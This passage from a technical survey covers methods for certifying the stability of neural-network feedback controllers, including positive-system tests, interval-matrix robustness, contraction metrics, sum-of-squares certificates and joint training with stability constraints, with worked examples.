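which is unstable without control. For $u = sy$, the off-diagonal entries become $5+s$ and $6+2s$, so the Metzler condition requires $s \ge -3$. The determinant is $-37 - 29s$, so the Hurwitz condition requires $s < -37/29 \approx -1.276$. The network imitates a PID controller, which responds to the error, its integral and its rate of change. It stays within these limits for measurements up to $y = 12.2$.

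They use the linear Lyapunov function to certify that $y$ stays below 12.2 at all times. The ratio of the smaller entry of $v$ to the larger is 0.42, so the certificate covers the non-negative starting states with $x_1 + x_2 \le 0.42 \times 12.2 \approx 5.12$. This takes 0.0005 seconds, while the IQC method takes 1.03 seconds and certifies an ellipse that is smaller in their plot. However, the ellipse isn't restricted to non-negative starting states.

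The lemma behind this region needs a correction for other plants. It limits only the initial measurement $Cx_0$, which is enough here because both entries of $C$ are equal. In the pest example, a population with no adults and ten thousand young satisfies the lemma's condition because its initial measurement is zero, but the young soon mature and the population escapes. Limiting $v^\top x_0$ instead is always valid if the limit is chosen so that $Cx$ stays in range. This also gives a larger region in the paper's own example, with an area of about 31 instead of 13.

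Their sampling method, which uses a quadratic $V$, took 5.45 seconds and gave the ellipse $V \le 32$, which covers an area of about 84 in the non-negative quadrant. The sector condition fails where $y$ is above 12.2, so only the samples support that part of the ellipse. The ellipse could hardly be larger, because the loop has a second equilibrium near $(3.8, 8.4)$, where $V$ is about 38. This equilibrium exists because the network's chord reaches the critical slope at $y = 12.2$.

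### Which plants and policies qualify

Positivity excludes most machines. For a mass described by its position and velocity, the closed-loop matrix has the form

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ a & b \end{bmatrix}.$$

The Hurwitz condition requires $a < 0$, meaning that the force pulls the mass back, but the Metzler condition requires $a \ge 0$. No policy can satisfy both, so in these coordinates the theorem cannot certify a pendulum that a motor balances upright. A strongly damped machine may be positive in other coordinates, if $B$ and $C$ remain non-negative there.

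Even for a suitable plant, the policy's sector must fit between the two limits. In the 2025 example, the linear policy $u = -5y$ stabilizes the plant, but the test rejects it because $-5$ is below $-3$. The upper limit is just as strict, and a network that reproduced only the PID controller's proportional gain of $-1.25$ would leave the plant unstable. A loose sector can therefore fail the test even when the policy itself satisfies both conditions, and the local bounds usually loosen as the region grows.

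### Layers with a continuum of neurons

In *Stabilization of linear finite-dimensional systems using continuous neural networks*, Loko, Meurer and Prieur also make the size of the test independent of the number of neurons, without assuming a positive plant. They study the limit of very wide networks, where each layer has one neuron for every number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and integrals replace sums over neurons. They pass a layer's inputs and outputs through the remaining weights to the policy's output and require a sector condition between the two results, rather than bounding each neuron separately.

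The matrix inequality has $n + p\ell$ rows for $n$ states, $p$ policy outputs and $\ell$ layers. With 4 states, 1 output and 2 layers, it has 6 rows regardless of the layers' width. A test with a constraint for each of 64 units has 68 rows.

The sector condition is much stricter than it looks, because Loko and colleagues require it to hold for every pattern of inputs between given limits. If half of a layer's ReLU units receive $+1$, the other half receive $-1$, and all have equal weight, the inputs average to 0 but the outputs average to 0.5. No sector through the origin contains the point $(0, 0.5)$. Similar patterns rule out any activation function that isn't linear between the limits.

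In the examples, the activation functions are linear throughout the certified ellipses. The examples use networks of saturating units to stabilize $\dot x_1 = x_2$, $\dot x_2 = x_1 - u$. The certified ellipse has an area of about 4.7 for a network with one layer and about 7.4 for a different network with two. In the one-layer network, no unit saturates while $|x_1 + x_2| \le 3$, and $|x_1 + x_2|$ never exceeds 0.83 in the certified ellipse, so the policy there is $u = 4(x_1 + x_2)$.

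The condition would only need to hold for input patterns that some state produces. In this example, all inputs in a layer have the same sign, so the weighted outputs would satisfy a sector bound even with some units saturated. The small matrix inequality may therefore be useful for networks with such structure, but an analyst would have to prove the condition for each network.

### Plants with interval matrices

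So far the plant's matrices were known exactly. In practice, a designer may know only that each entry lies in some interval. For positive plants this causes little difficulty. If the policy only removes material, so that $S_1 \le S_2 \le 0$, it is enough to test

$$\underline A + \overline B S_1C \ \text{ for Metzler} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline A + \underline B S_2C \ \text{ for Hurwitz},$$

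where the bars mark lower and upper limits. If each adult insect produces between 1.9 and 2.1 young, for instance, the admissible slopes shrink from $[-2,-1)$ to $[-1.9,-1.1)$.

The problem is much harder for general plants. Zhang and Xu, in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, build on the local certificate of Yin and colleagues, so they bound each activation rather than the whole policy. That certificate contains $A^\top PA$, which is quadratic in the uncertain matrix $A$. They rewrite the certificate as a larger inequality that is linear in $A$ and $B$, so they only need to find one $P$ that works at every corner of the intervals, as with the box of derivative bounds. The proof also holds if the plant's parameters vary within the intervals from step to step.

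With $n$ states and $m$ actions there can be up to $2^{n(n+m)}$ corners. That is 64 for a pendulum, but $2^{96}$ for a plant with 8 states and 4 actions. To avoid listing them, Zhang and Xu bound the effect of each uncertain entry separately. If an entry deviates from its middle value by $f$ with $|f| \le r$, then for any $\gamma > 0$

$$2f\,ab \le \gamma r^2a^2 + \frac{b^2}{\gamma}.$$

The right side no longer contains $f$, and the solver can choose $\gamma$. They derive three matrix inequalities from this idea and prove that either all three have a solution or none does. The choice between them therefore affects only computing time. For the pendulum policy with 64 units, the three versions have 203, 137 and 2,549 unknowns. The version with 137 was the fastest in all their experiments.

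The method was tested on a row of one to four carts connected by springs and dampers whose coefficients are known to within 5 percent. The networks have two layers of 8 or 16 tanh units. The table compares the corner test with the fastest relaxed version.

| Carts | States | Corner test | Relaxed test | Certified volume lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s | none |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 s | 0.14 s | 0.2% |
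| 3 | 6 | 673 s | 0.17 s | 0.7% |
| 4 | 8 | over 3 hours | 0.32 s | – |

The relaxation loses almost nothing compared with the corner test, but both tests treat the uncertain entries as independent. In the pendulum example, only the length is unknown, and it lies between 0.49 and 0.51 m. A shorter pendulum falls faster but also responds more strongly to the motor. The intervals allow the fastest fall together with the weakest response, which no actual length produces. The certified area, 1.56 in the plane of angle and angular velocity, may therefore be smaller than necessary. The certificate also applies only to the linearized pendulum, so it does not account for the error from linearizing the sine term.

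### Keep-Close: staying near a trusted controller

A designer who already trusts a conventional controller may care more about how differently the network will behave than about convergence. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati and Aouf (2026) bound the difference between two closed loops that start in the same state and receive the same command signal $d$. One consists of the uncertain plant and the network $\pi$, and the other consists of a linear reference model and a trusted controller $\pi^*$.

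Let $x$ and $\hat x$ be the states of the two loops and $\zeta = x - \hat x$ their difference, which starts at zero. The two controllers' actions differ by

$$\pi(d,x) - \pi^*(d,\hat x) = \underbrace{\pi(d,x) - \pi(d,\hat x)}_{\Lambda\,\zeta} + \underbrace{\pi(d,\hat x) - \pi^*(d,\hat x)}_{\text{training error}}.$$

The mean-value theorem turns the first part into a matrix $\Lambda$ of the network's partial derivatives times $\zeta$. Zenati and Aouf split the training error into a linear part and a remainder, and describe the remainder and the plant's uncertainty by IQCs. A matrix inequality then yields a bound $\gamma$ on the total deviation of the output $y$ from the reference output $\hat y$:

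$$\|y - \hat y\|_2 \le \gamma\sqrt{\|d\|_2^2 + \|\hat x\|_2^2}.$$

A related pair of matrix inequalities gives a number $\sigma$ such that the largest deviation at any instant is at most $\sigma$ times the same square root.

A scalar loop shows how the construction works. Let the plant be $\dot x = -x + u$, the trusted controller $u = -\hat x + d$ and the network $u = -\tanh x + d$. Then

$$\dot\zeta = -(1+\delta)\,\zeta + (\hat x - \tanh\hat x), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1.$$

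While $|\hat x| \le 1$, the training error is at most $0.24\,|\hat x|$. The difference equation has a gain of at most 1, so $\|\zeta\|_2 \le 0.24\,\|\hat x\|_2$, and a similar calculation gives $|\zeta(t)| \le 0.17\,\|\hat x\|_2$ at every instant. These numbers depend only on the reference loop, which the designer can simulate before running the network.

The bound is most informative for commands that decay to zero. If a robot arm must hold an angle of 0.5 rad, both $d$ and $\hat x$ stay at 0.5, and the square root grows without limit. After 100 seconds it is about 7.1, so the certified bound on the deviation is $7.1\,\sigma$ and still rising, even if the actual deviation has settled.

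For policies with several outputs, $\Lambda$ should be the averaged Jacobian, because the proof relies on a single intermediate point that may not exist. The theorems also let $P$ depend on the intermediate point and assume a limit on how fast that point moves, but the point can jump. This assumption is unnecessary if $P$ is constant.

Zenati and Aouf apply the method to a one-link robot arm and to an Apollo lander descending through an atmosphere. The arm obeys

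$$\ddot\theta = -10\sin\theta - 2\dot\theta + \tau,$$

and a network with 13 tanh units sets the torque $\tau$ so that the arm imitates the reference model $\ddot\theta_r = -9\theta_r - 6\dot\theta_r + 9d$. They treat $\theta - \sin\theta$ as the uncertainty. For angles up to 90 degrees it lies in the sector $[0, 0.364]$. Its slope reaches 1, so the limit of 0.364 is valid in a sector constraint but not in a slope constraint. They place the remainder of the training error in the sector $[-0.2, 0.2]$.

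The printed derivatives of the arm's network can't all be right. They imply that near rest the torque pushes the arm further in the direction of its displacement, by about 11.2 per radian. Gravity pulls back with only 10 per radian, so the arm would move away from rest and no finite $\gamma$ could exist. The network's response to the command is printed as $-7$, while the trusted controller's is $+9$. Reversing both signs would give a plausible controller, so this is probably a sign error, but anyone reproducing the certificate has to resolve it first.

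## Certificates that keep the Jacobian set or use polynomials, 2021 to 2026

Jin and Lavaei's sector inequalities, one for each partial derivative, describe the box of possible Jacobians exactly. Their test loses accuracy when it multiplies each inequality by a constant and adds the results. An analyst can avoid this loss by testing the Jacobian matrices directly. Replacing the quadratic inequalities and the quadratic $V$ with higher-degree polynomials can also tighten the test.

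### The cost of constant multipliers

Take a damped mass on a spring whose policy reads position and speed:

$$\ddot x = -x - 2\dot x + \pi(x,\dot x), \qquad \pi(0,0) = 0.$$

Suppose that both partial derivatives of $\pi$ lie in $[-r,r]$. By the averaged-Jacobian identity, the state $z = (x,\dot x)$ follows at each moment

$$\dot z = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1+\delta_1 & -2+\delta_2 \end{bmatrix} z, \qquad |\delta_1|, |\delta_2| \le r.$$

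These matrices form a box with four corners. As before, the corner test asks for one matrix $P$ that makes $V = z^\top Pz$ decrease at all four. For $r = 0.9$,

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.55 \\ 0.55 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

works, and the test succeeds up to about $r = 0.91$. The multiplier test replaces the four 2-by-2 inequalities with a single 4-by-4 one, and it fails once $r$ exceeds $2\sqrt2 - 2 \approx 0.83$. No test could go beyond 1, because the policy $\pi = x$ cancels the spring.

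The difference comes from how each test treats the policy's contribution to $\dot V$, which is $2s(q_1+q_2)$, where $s$ is a linear function of the state and $q_j = \delta_jz_j$. In the worst case each part contributes $2r|s||z_j|$, and the corner test uses exactly this value. The multiplier test uses the upper bound

$$2r|s||z_j| \le \frac{s^2}{\lambda_j} + \lambda_jr^2z_j^2.$$

The two sides are equal only when $\lambda_j = |s|/(r|z_j|)$. This ratio changes with the direction of the state, but the solver has to choose one $\lambda_j$ for all states.

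### Which corners matter

A policy with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs has up to $2^{mn}$ corners, but most of them are unnecessary. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use an older result about interval matrices that explains why. Let $A$ be an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries lie in intervals with midpoints $A^c$ and half-widths $A^\Delta$. For any vector $v$,

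$$v^\top Av \le v^\top A^cv + |v|^\top A^\Delta|v|,$$

where $|v|$ takes the absolute value of each entry. Equality holds when each entry of $A$ is at the upper or lower end of its interval according to the sign of $v_iv_j$. Only the signs of $v$ matter, so to find the largest value of $v^\top Av$ over all unit vectors it is enough to check $2^n$ matrices instead of $2^{n^2}$. For a quadrotor with 10 states, that means 1,024 matrices instead of more than $10^{30}$. Reversing all the signs of $v$ gives the same matrix, so 512 would do.

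The same argument reduces the number of corners to check in the box of policy Jacobians. For a linear plant, the uncertain part of $\dot V$ is $2\sum_{ij}(B^\top Px)_i\,\Delta_{ij}\,x_j$, so the worst $\Delta_{ij}$ depends only on the sign of $(B^\top Px)_i\,x_j$. These signs form at most $2^{m+n-1}$ patterns. With 12 inputs and 4 outputs, it is enough to check 32,768 of the about 280 trillion corners. With two inputs and one output, all four corners must still be checked.

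### Contraction over a region

Testing the Jacobian at every state can prove more than convergence to a known equilibrium. A closed loop is *contracting* if all its trajectories approach one another exponentially. Let $F(x)$ be the Jacobian of the whole closed loop, including the plant, and let $\xi$ be a tiny displacement between two neighbouring trajectories. Then $\dot\xi = F(x)\,\xi$. If we measure the squared length of $\xi$ by $\xi^\top M(x)\,\xi$, with a positive definite matrix $M(x)$ that may vary with the state, this length shrinks whenever

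$$MF + F^\top M + \dot M \preceq -2cM, \qquad c > 0,$$

where $\dot M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes along the trajectory. With a constant $M$, this is the common-$P$ condition again.

Contraction is useful when a machine has to follow a moving target. Suppose a planner supplies a feasible trajectory $x'(t)$ with actions $u'(t)$. Harapanahalli and colleagues apply $u = \pi(x) - \pi(x') + u'$, which requires evaluating the network twice. The trajectory $x'$ is then a solution of the closed loop, so a contracting loop converges to it. Their proof requires the action to enter the plant linearly and the metric $M$ to satisfy an extra condition on how it varies in the directions that the action can push. *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories* (2024) studies convergence to one particular trajectory, which is a weaker property than contraction.

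The inequality has to hold at infinitely many states. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, reduces this to one eigenvalue calculation per box of states. Interval bounds on the policy, its Jacobian, the plant and the metric give a lower and an upper limit for each entry of $S(x) = MF + F^\top M + \dot M$. He then builds a constant matrix $G$ from the upper limits on the diagonal and the largest possible magnitudes elsewhere. For every state in the box and every $v$,

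$$v^\top S(x)\,v \le |v|^\top G\,|v|,$$

so if no eigenvalue of $G$ is positive, $S(x)$ is negative semidefinite throughout the box.

With two states, $G$ gives the same answer as checking every corner of the interval matrix. With three or more, it can be more conservative. For example, the 3-by-3 matrix with every entry equal to $-1$ has eigenvalues $-3$, 0 and 0, but the corresponding $G$ has ones off the diagonal and an eigenvalue of 1. Shrinking the boxes does not remove this conservatism, but the test with $2^n$ matrices avoids it.

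### Splitting the state space

Smaller boxes do reduce the error in the intervals. Consider the scalar closed loop

$$\dot x = \sin x - 1.5\tanh x, \qquad |x| \le 1.$$

Its derivative, $\cos x - 1.5\,\mathrm{sech}^2x$, is never above $-0.09$, so the loop is contracting. An interval calculation over the whole range gives an upper bound of $0.37$, because it combines the largest cosine, at $x = 0$, with the smallest slope of tanh, at $x = \pm1$. The bound is negative, as required, on $[0,\,0.5]$, where it is $-0.18$, but it is $0.25$ on $[0.5,\,1]$. Repeatedly halving the intervals that fail proves contraction with ten pieces, the smallest near the ends of the range.

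Davydov's adaptive version splits each failing box into $2^n$ parts. In his experiment, on an inverted pendulum with two states, he instead used a regular grid and trained the policy and the metric with the eigenvalues of all the $G$ matrices as the loss. The policy has two hidden layers of 16 units, and the metric comes from a network with two hidden layers of 32. He began with a very small region and 256 boxes, enlarged the region whenever every box passed, and used a finer grid if training stalled. After 20,000 epochs, the certified region included all angles within 160 degrees of upright and all speeds up to 5.33 rad/s. He reports no running times.

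This region is much wider than Yin and colleagues' 42 degrees, but the results are not comparable. Davydov's motor can supply four times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, and his model has no friction. His box is also not a region of attraction, because a pendulum at 160 degrees that is moving outward leaves it immediately. A proof of convergence would need a smaller set that trajectories cannot leave, such as a ball around the equilibrium, measured in the distance that $M$ defines. He also sets $c = 0$ in the derivation, which by itself proves only that distances do not grow, although eigenvalues strictly below zero would give a positive contraction rate.

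A grid with 16 intervals per state needs 256 boxes for two states but about $10^{12}$ for ten. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore certify the quadrotor's whole region as one box, using linear bounds and the 1,024 corner matrices. They also bound a different matrix, because symmetrizing too early makes the intervals wider. In the scalar case, let $M = \Theta^2$. The contraction expression can be written as

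$$2\Theta\big(\dot\Theta + \Theta(F+c)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad 2\Theta^2F + 2\Theta\dot\Theta + 2c\,\Theta^2.$$

For $\Theta \in [0.5, 1]$, $\dot\Theta \in [-2, -1.5]$, $F \in [-1,1]$ and $c = 0.5$, interval arithmetic gives $[-5, 0]$ for the first form and $[-5.75, 1.5]$ for the second. The two forms are equal, but only the first form's interval proves contraction. Using the first form, they trained a policy and a metric and verified a ten-dimensional region in under ten minutes, excluding compilation.

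For discrete time, *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that matrix inequalities are hard for general-purpose verifiers in high dimensions and require a differentiable closed loop. A ReLU policy does not meet this requirement, though generalized gradients can often be used instead.

### Sums of squares

All the quadratic-constraint tests so far use a quadratic $V$, and for some plants no quadratic $V$ can prove global stability. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, analyse one such plant, a Duffing oscillator, which is a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

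$$\dot z_1 = z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -z_1 - z_2 - z_1^3 + u.$$

For $V = z^\top Pz$, the cubic force adds $-2(p_{12}z_1 + p_{22}z_2)\,z_1^3$ to $\dot V$. This term is positive in some directions and grows as the fourth power of the distance from the origin. The other terms grow at most as the square, so $V$ must increase far enough from the origin in those directions.

The energy $V = \tfrac12z_1^2 + \tfrac14z_1^4 + \tfrac12z_2^2$ does better. The cubic terms cancel, leaving $\dot V = -z_2^2 + z_2u$. Let the policy be one ReLU unit that brakes motion in the positive direction, $u = -w$ with $w = \max\{0,z_2\}$. The unit satisfies the equality $w(w-z_2) = 0$, and

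$$-\dot V + w(w-z_2) = z_2^2 + w^2.$$

The right side is a sum of squares and the added term is zero, so $V$ never increases. It stays constant only while $z_2 = 0$, and then the spring sets the mass moving again unless $z_1 = 0$ as well. The closed loop therefore converges from every starting state.

A *sum-of-squares certificate* generalizes this. Suppose that polynomial inequalities $g_i \ge 0$ and equalities $h_j = 0$ describe the network. The solver looks for a polynomial $V$, sum-of-squares polynomials $\sigma_i$ and arbitrary polynomials $t_j$ such that

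$$-\dot V - \sum_i\sigma_ig_i - \sum_jt_jh_j$$

is a sum of squares. This is the S-procedure with multipliers that may vary with the state, which removes the limitation that cost the damped mass part of its range. The constraints can also include products of the $g_i$.

The search is a semidefinite program because a polynomial $p$ is a sum of squares exactly when $p = m^\top Qm$, where $m$ is a vector of monomials and $Q$ is positive semidefinite. Matching coefficients gives linear constraints on $Q$. Some conservatism remains, because a polynomial can be non-negative without being a sum of squares. Motzkin's polynomial $x^4y^2 + x^2y^4 + 1 - 3x^2y^2$ is the standard example.

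### Why the program grows

To represent a polynomial of degree $2d$ in $N$ variables, $Q$ needs up to $\binom{N+d}{d}$ rows. The variables include the output of every unit as well as the states:

| Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (2 states, 4 units) | 7 | 28 | 84 |
| 12 (12 states, no units) | 13 | 91 | 455 |
| 66 (2 states, 64 units) | 67 | 2,278 | 52,394 |

The last row matches the size of Yin and colleagues' pendulum problem. At degree 4, $Q$ would have about 2.6 million distinct entries. Solvers can leave out monomials to make $Q$ smaller, but they may then miss a certificate.

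Newton and Papachristodoulou used a $V$ of degree 4 to prove global stability for a Duffing system whose policy has two layers of two ReLU units. The discrete-time version was too large to solve, probably because substituting a cubic update into a quartic $V$ gives degree 12. A matrix $Q$ with all monomials then has 924 rows, compared with 84 in continuous time.

For comparison, they linearized the plant and put a sector bound on the cubic term, and could then verify stability only in a circle of radius 0.2. The sector bound on the plant alone cannot explain such a small circle, because without the network the circle criterion accepts the cubic force for displacements up to about 1.73. The polynomial method did much better, but we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from the better model of the plant and how much from the better model of the network. The uncontrolled oscillator is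 already globally stable, so the certificate proves that the network does not destabilize it.

### Activations with exact polynomial descriptions

ReLU units have an exact polynomial description, but tanh satisfies no polynomial equation. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, propose to build networks from similar functions that do. For tanh they use

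$$y = \frac{cx}{\sqrt{1+(cx)^2}}, \qquad\text{which is equivalent to}\qquad y^2\big(1+(cx)^2\big) = (cx)^2, \quad xy \ge 0.$$

With $c = 1.171$, this function is always within about 0.045 of tanh. They approximate softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, by the positive solution $y$ of $y(y-x) = 0.48$.

They also suggest describing an existing tanh network as the substitute plus a small bounded error. Used alone, this description would allow a nonzero output at zero input, so it couldn't prove convergence to the origin. Adding the ordinary sector bound would fix this by forcing the output to be zero there.

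Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) develop the method further in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* and show that it also covers recurrent networks. In their first example, a policy made of two softplus-like units controls a mass on a spring with a bounded damping force. They use a quartic $V$ to prove global stability of the discrete-time model.

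The solver works to a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, and the printed $V$ contains linear terms with coefficients of about $10^{-7}$. These terms make $V$ slightly negative very close to the origin, and a Lyapunov function cannot be negative. They are almost certainly rounding errors, but a strict proof would require removing them and checking the result again.

### Certifying a region with polynomials

In a local proof, a polynomial function can seem to show that an unstable system is stable. Both papers illustrate this with $x(k+1) = 2x(k)$. On $|x| \le \tfrac12$, the function $V = \tfrac15(x^2-4)^2$ is positive, and it decreases at every step because it has a maximum at the origin and the state moves away from the origin. A quadratic $x^\top Px$ with positive definite $P$ cannot give this false result because its minimum is at the origin.

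Detailleur and colleagues rule out such functions by requiring that the state never leave the region. If $V$ were lowest at some point other than the origin, the next state from there would still be in the region and would have a lower value, which is a contradiction. The region becomes another unknown, which makes the problem nonconvex, so they alternate between two steps. One step enlarges the region as far as possible without changing its shape. The other fixes some of the multipliers and changes the shape, requiring the new region to contain the old one.

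They tried this on the plant

$$x_1(k+1) = x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad x_2(k+1) = 1.05x_2 + 0.1\,\mathrm{sat}(u),$$

with a ReLU network that has two layers of 5 units and imitates model predictive control. Two more ReLU units model the saturation. No policy can recover once $|x_2| \ge 2$. With polynomials of degree 6, the region stopped growing after seven rounds. Along the line $x_1 = 0$, the printed polynomial reaches from about $-0.93$ to $0.94$, a little under half of the recoverable range. The region is smaller than the set where the original predictive controller works, though it includes some states outside that set.

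These networks are small. Detailleur and colleagues report that Korda (2022) used the same kind of description to analyse networks of up to several hundred neurons. They also cite a proof that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a closed loop with a single neuron, so no fast method is likely to settle every case.

### Region and computing time on the same system

Neither Davydov nor Detailleur and colleagues run a quadratic-constraint test on their own examples, so their papers do not measure the gain in certified region. Three other comparisons use the same closed loop for both methods:

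| System | Cheaper test | More expensive test | Gain in certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three carts on springs | Relaxed interval test, 0.17 s | Corner test, 673 s | 0.7% in volume |
| Pendulum with a recurrent policy | Quadratic constraints, 2 s | Verifier that splits the region, 9 min | 51 times the area |
| Duffing oscillator | Linearized plant with sector bounds | Sum of squares, degree 4 | The whole plane instead of a circle of radius 0.2 |

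The carts are from Zhang and Xu, who use corners to represent uncertain plant parameters. The pendulum is from Junnarkar and colleagues. Newton and Papachristodoulou give no times for the Duffing comparison.

On the carts, the corner test took about 4,000 times as long as the other version. It gained almost nothing because both versions use the same sector bounds for the network and differ only in how they treat the plant's parameters. On the pendulum, the slower method took about 270 times as long, but it used no sector bounds.

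## Training policies to satisfy the constraints, 2020 to 2026

A policy that works well can still fail its stability test because of how its weights produce the output. The policy $-0.6\tanh x$ passes the local sector test on the plant $x(k+1) = 1.1\,x(k) + u(k)$. Adding two units that contribute $5\tanh x$ and $-5\tanh x$ leaves every action unchanged, because they cancel. But if the test gives each unit its own sector, it must allow the two units to respond differently to the same input. For $|x| \le 1$, each tanh lies between $0.76x$ and $x$, so the test must allow for the pair contributing up to $1.19|x|$ in either direction, which is enough to make the state grow.

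Ordinary training depends only on a network's actions or rewards. These can be identical for two networks even when only one can be certified, so training may well end with weights that no solver can certify. From 2020 on, researchers therefore made the certificate part of the training problem.

### Why joint design is not convex

For fixed weights, the decrease condition is linear in the Lyapunov matrix $P$ and the multipliers. If the weights are also unknown, they multiply both, and the problem is no longer convex. This happens even with linear policies. Take a plant with two states and two actions,

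$$x(k+1) = 0.5\,x(k) + u(k),$$

and the policies $u = (2x_2, 0)$ and $u = (0, 2x_1)$. Under either one, both eigenvalues of the closed loop are 0.5, so the state converges. Their average is $u = (x_2, x_1)$, which gives an eigenvalue of 1.5, so the state diverges.

Linear control theory has a standard remedy. For a policy $u = Kx$, let $Q = P^{-1}$ and $L = KQ$. The Lyapunov condition then becomes

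$$\begin{bmatrix} Q & (AQ+BL)^\top \\ AQ+BL & Q \end{bmatrix} \succ 0,$$

which is linear in $Q$ and $L$, and the policy is $K = LQ^{-1}$. In the example, $Q = \mathrm{diag}(8,1)$ works for the first policy and $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1,8)$ for the second. Averaging the two $Q$ matrices and the two $L$ matrices gives the policy $u = (0.22x_2,\ 0.22x_1)$. Its eigenvalues are 0.72 and 0.28, so it is stable, as convexity guarantees.

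### Extending the change of variables to networks

Sector constraints cause a further difficulty when the policy is a network. A unit with sector $[\alpha,\beta]$, input $v = Wx$ and multiplier $\lambda$ adds the term $-2\alpha\beta\lambda(Wx)^2$ to the decrease condition. This term makes the condition easier to satisfy as the weights grow in either direction, so $W$ and $-W$ may both satisfy it even though their average, zero, does not.

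The term vanishes if $\alpha = 0$. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) uses this restriction when training networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant. The restriction probably does little harm there, because a Lipschitz constant depends mainly on the upper slope limits. But for a plant that is unstable without its policy, $\alpha = 0$ rules out any certificate, just as the global sector of tanh does.

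In their work on imitation learning, Yin and colleagues kept the lower limit and rewrote each unit's output as

$$w = \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,v + \frac{\beta-\alpha}{2}\,z, \qquad |z| \le |v|.$$

For $|x| \le 3$, the policy $-0.6\tanh x$ can be written as $-0.4x - 0.2z$. The first term is linear, and $z$ lies in the fixed sector $[-1,1]$, so the policy is a known gain plus an error of at most $0.2|x|$.

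Applying this to every unit turns the network matrix $N$ into a new matrix $\tilde N = f(N)$, which gives $u$ and all unit inputs $v$ in terms of $x$ and $z$. Let $Q_1 = P^{-1}$, let $Q_2$ be the inverse of the diagonal matrix of multipliers, and split the product of $\tilde N$ and $Q = \mathrm{diag}(Q_1,Q_2)$ into the blocks $L_1$ and $L_2$ (for $u$) and $L_3$ and $L_4$ (for $v$). The stability condition is then

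$$\begin{bmatrix} Q_1 & 0 & Q_1A^\top + L_1^\top B^\top & L_3^\top \\ 0 & Q_2 & L_2^\top B^\top & L_4^\top \\ AQ_1 + BL_1 & BL_2 & Q_1 & 0 \\ L_3 & L_4 & 0 & Q_2 \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

It is linear in all the unknowns, and so is the state-limit condition, which becomes $h^\top Q_1h \le 1$.

The remaining nonconvex constraint is the equation $f(N)\,Q = L$, which requires that an actual layered network produce these matrices. The function $f$ includes the interval propagation that determines the sectors, so changing the weights also changes the sectors.

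### Alternating between training and certification

The complete problem of Yin and colleagues is to minimize

$$\eta_1\,\mathcal L(N) - \eta_2\log\det Q_1$$

subject to the matrix inequalities and $f(N)\,Q = L$. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far the network's actions are from those of an expert controller, and the second term rewards a large certified ellipsoid. The weights $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set the balance. The algorithm, known as the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), repeats three steps:

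- Gradient descent updates the network to imitate the expert, with a penalty on the mismatch $f(N)\,Q - L$.
- A semidefinite program updates $Q$ and $L$, with the network fixed.
- A matrix of prices on the mismatch increases wherever the mismatch persists.

The network has a certificate if the mismatch reaches zero, but the mismatch stayed above zero in the experiments. On a pendulum, the algorithm stopped after 16 iterations with a Frobenius-norm difference of 0.17 between $f(N)$ and $LQ^{-1}$. In two runs on a car, the differences were 0.14 and 0.08. The semidefinite program therefore certified a matrix close to the network's but not equal to it. Solving the ordinary stability test once more with the final weights fixed would be an easy way to check the network itself, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

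All the networks had two hidden layers of tanh units without biases. For the linearized pendulum model, the certified ellipse almost fills the permitted range of 2.5 rad and 6 rad/s. At 2.5 rad, the model's gravity torque is about four times the true one, so the proof is weak evidence about a real pendulum that far from upright.

The second system was a 5.5 percent scale model aircraft, with a linear controller as the expert. Both trained networks had a larger certified ellipse than the expert, and raising $\eta_2$ from 5 to 20 enlarged it further but made the imitation visibly worse. The expert's closed loop is linear and converges from every state, so only the state limits restrict its certified ellipse. Training therefore enlarged the ellipse that the state provably never leaves, rather than improving convergence.

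For the car, raising $\eta_2$ from 100 to 500 increased $\det Q_1$ from 543 to 663. Since volume is proportional to the square root of the determinant, the certified volume grew by about 10 percent, or 2.5 percent in each of the four directions. But the simulated steering moved further from the expert's. Yin and colleagues show the loss of accuracy only in plots, so we can't calculate how much accuracy was lost for a given increase in the region's size.

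The method scales poorly because the time per solver iteration grows with the cube of the number of unknowns in the semidefinite program. With 20 units and two states, there are 485 unknowns. With 64 units there would be 4,357, and each iteration would take about 700 times as long.

### Heat flow controlled from one end

Biazetto, Fiacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control*, applied the same algorithm to a plant with infinitely many states. The state is a profile $z(t,x)$ along a rod of length 1, such as its temperature, which obeys

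$$z_t = z_{xx} + 24z, \qquad z_x(t,0) = 0, \qquad z(t,1) = u(t).$$

Subscripts denote derivatives. Diffusion evens out the profile, the reaction term $24z$ amplifies it, and the policy sets the value at one end. The profile is a sum of cosine-shaped modes, and without control, mode $n$ grows at the rate $24 - (n-\tfrac12)^2\pi^2$. The first two modes grow at rates of about 21.5 and 1.8. The third has a rate of $-37.7$, so it decays, and all later modes decay faster. The policy therefore takes only the first two modes as input, and the expert is a predictive controller for those two.

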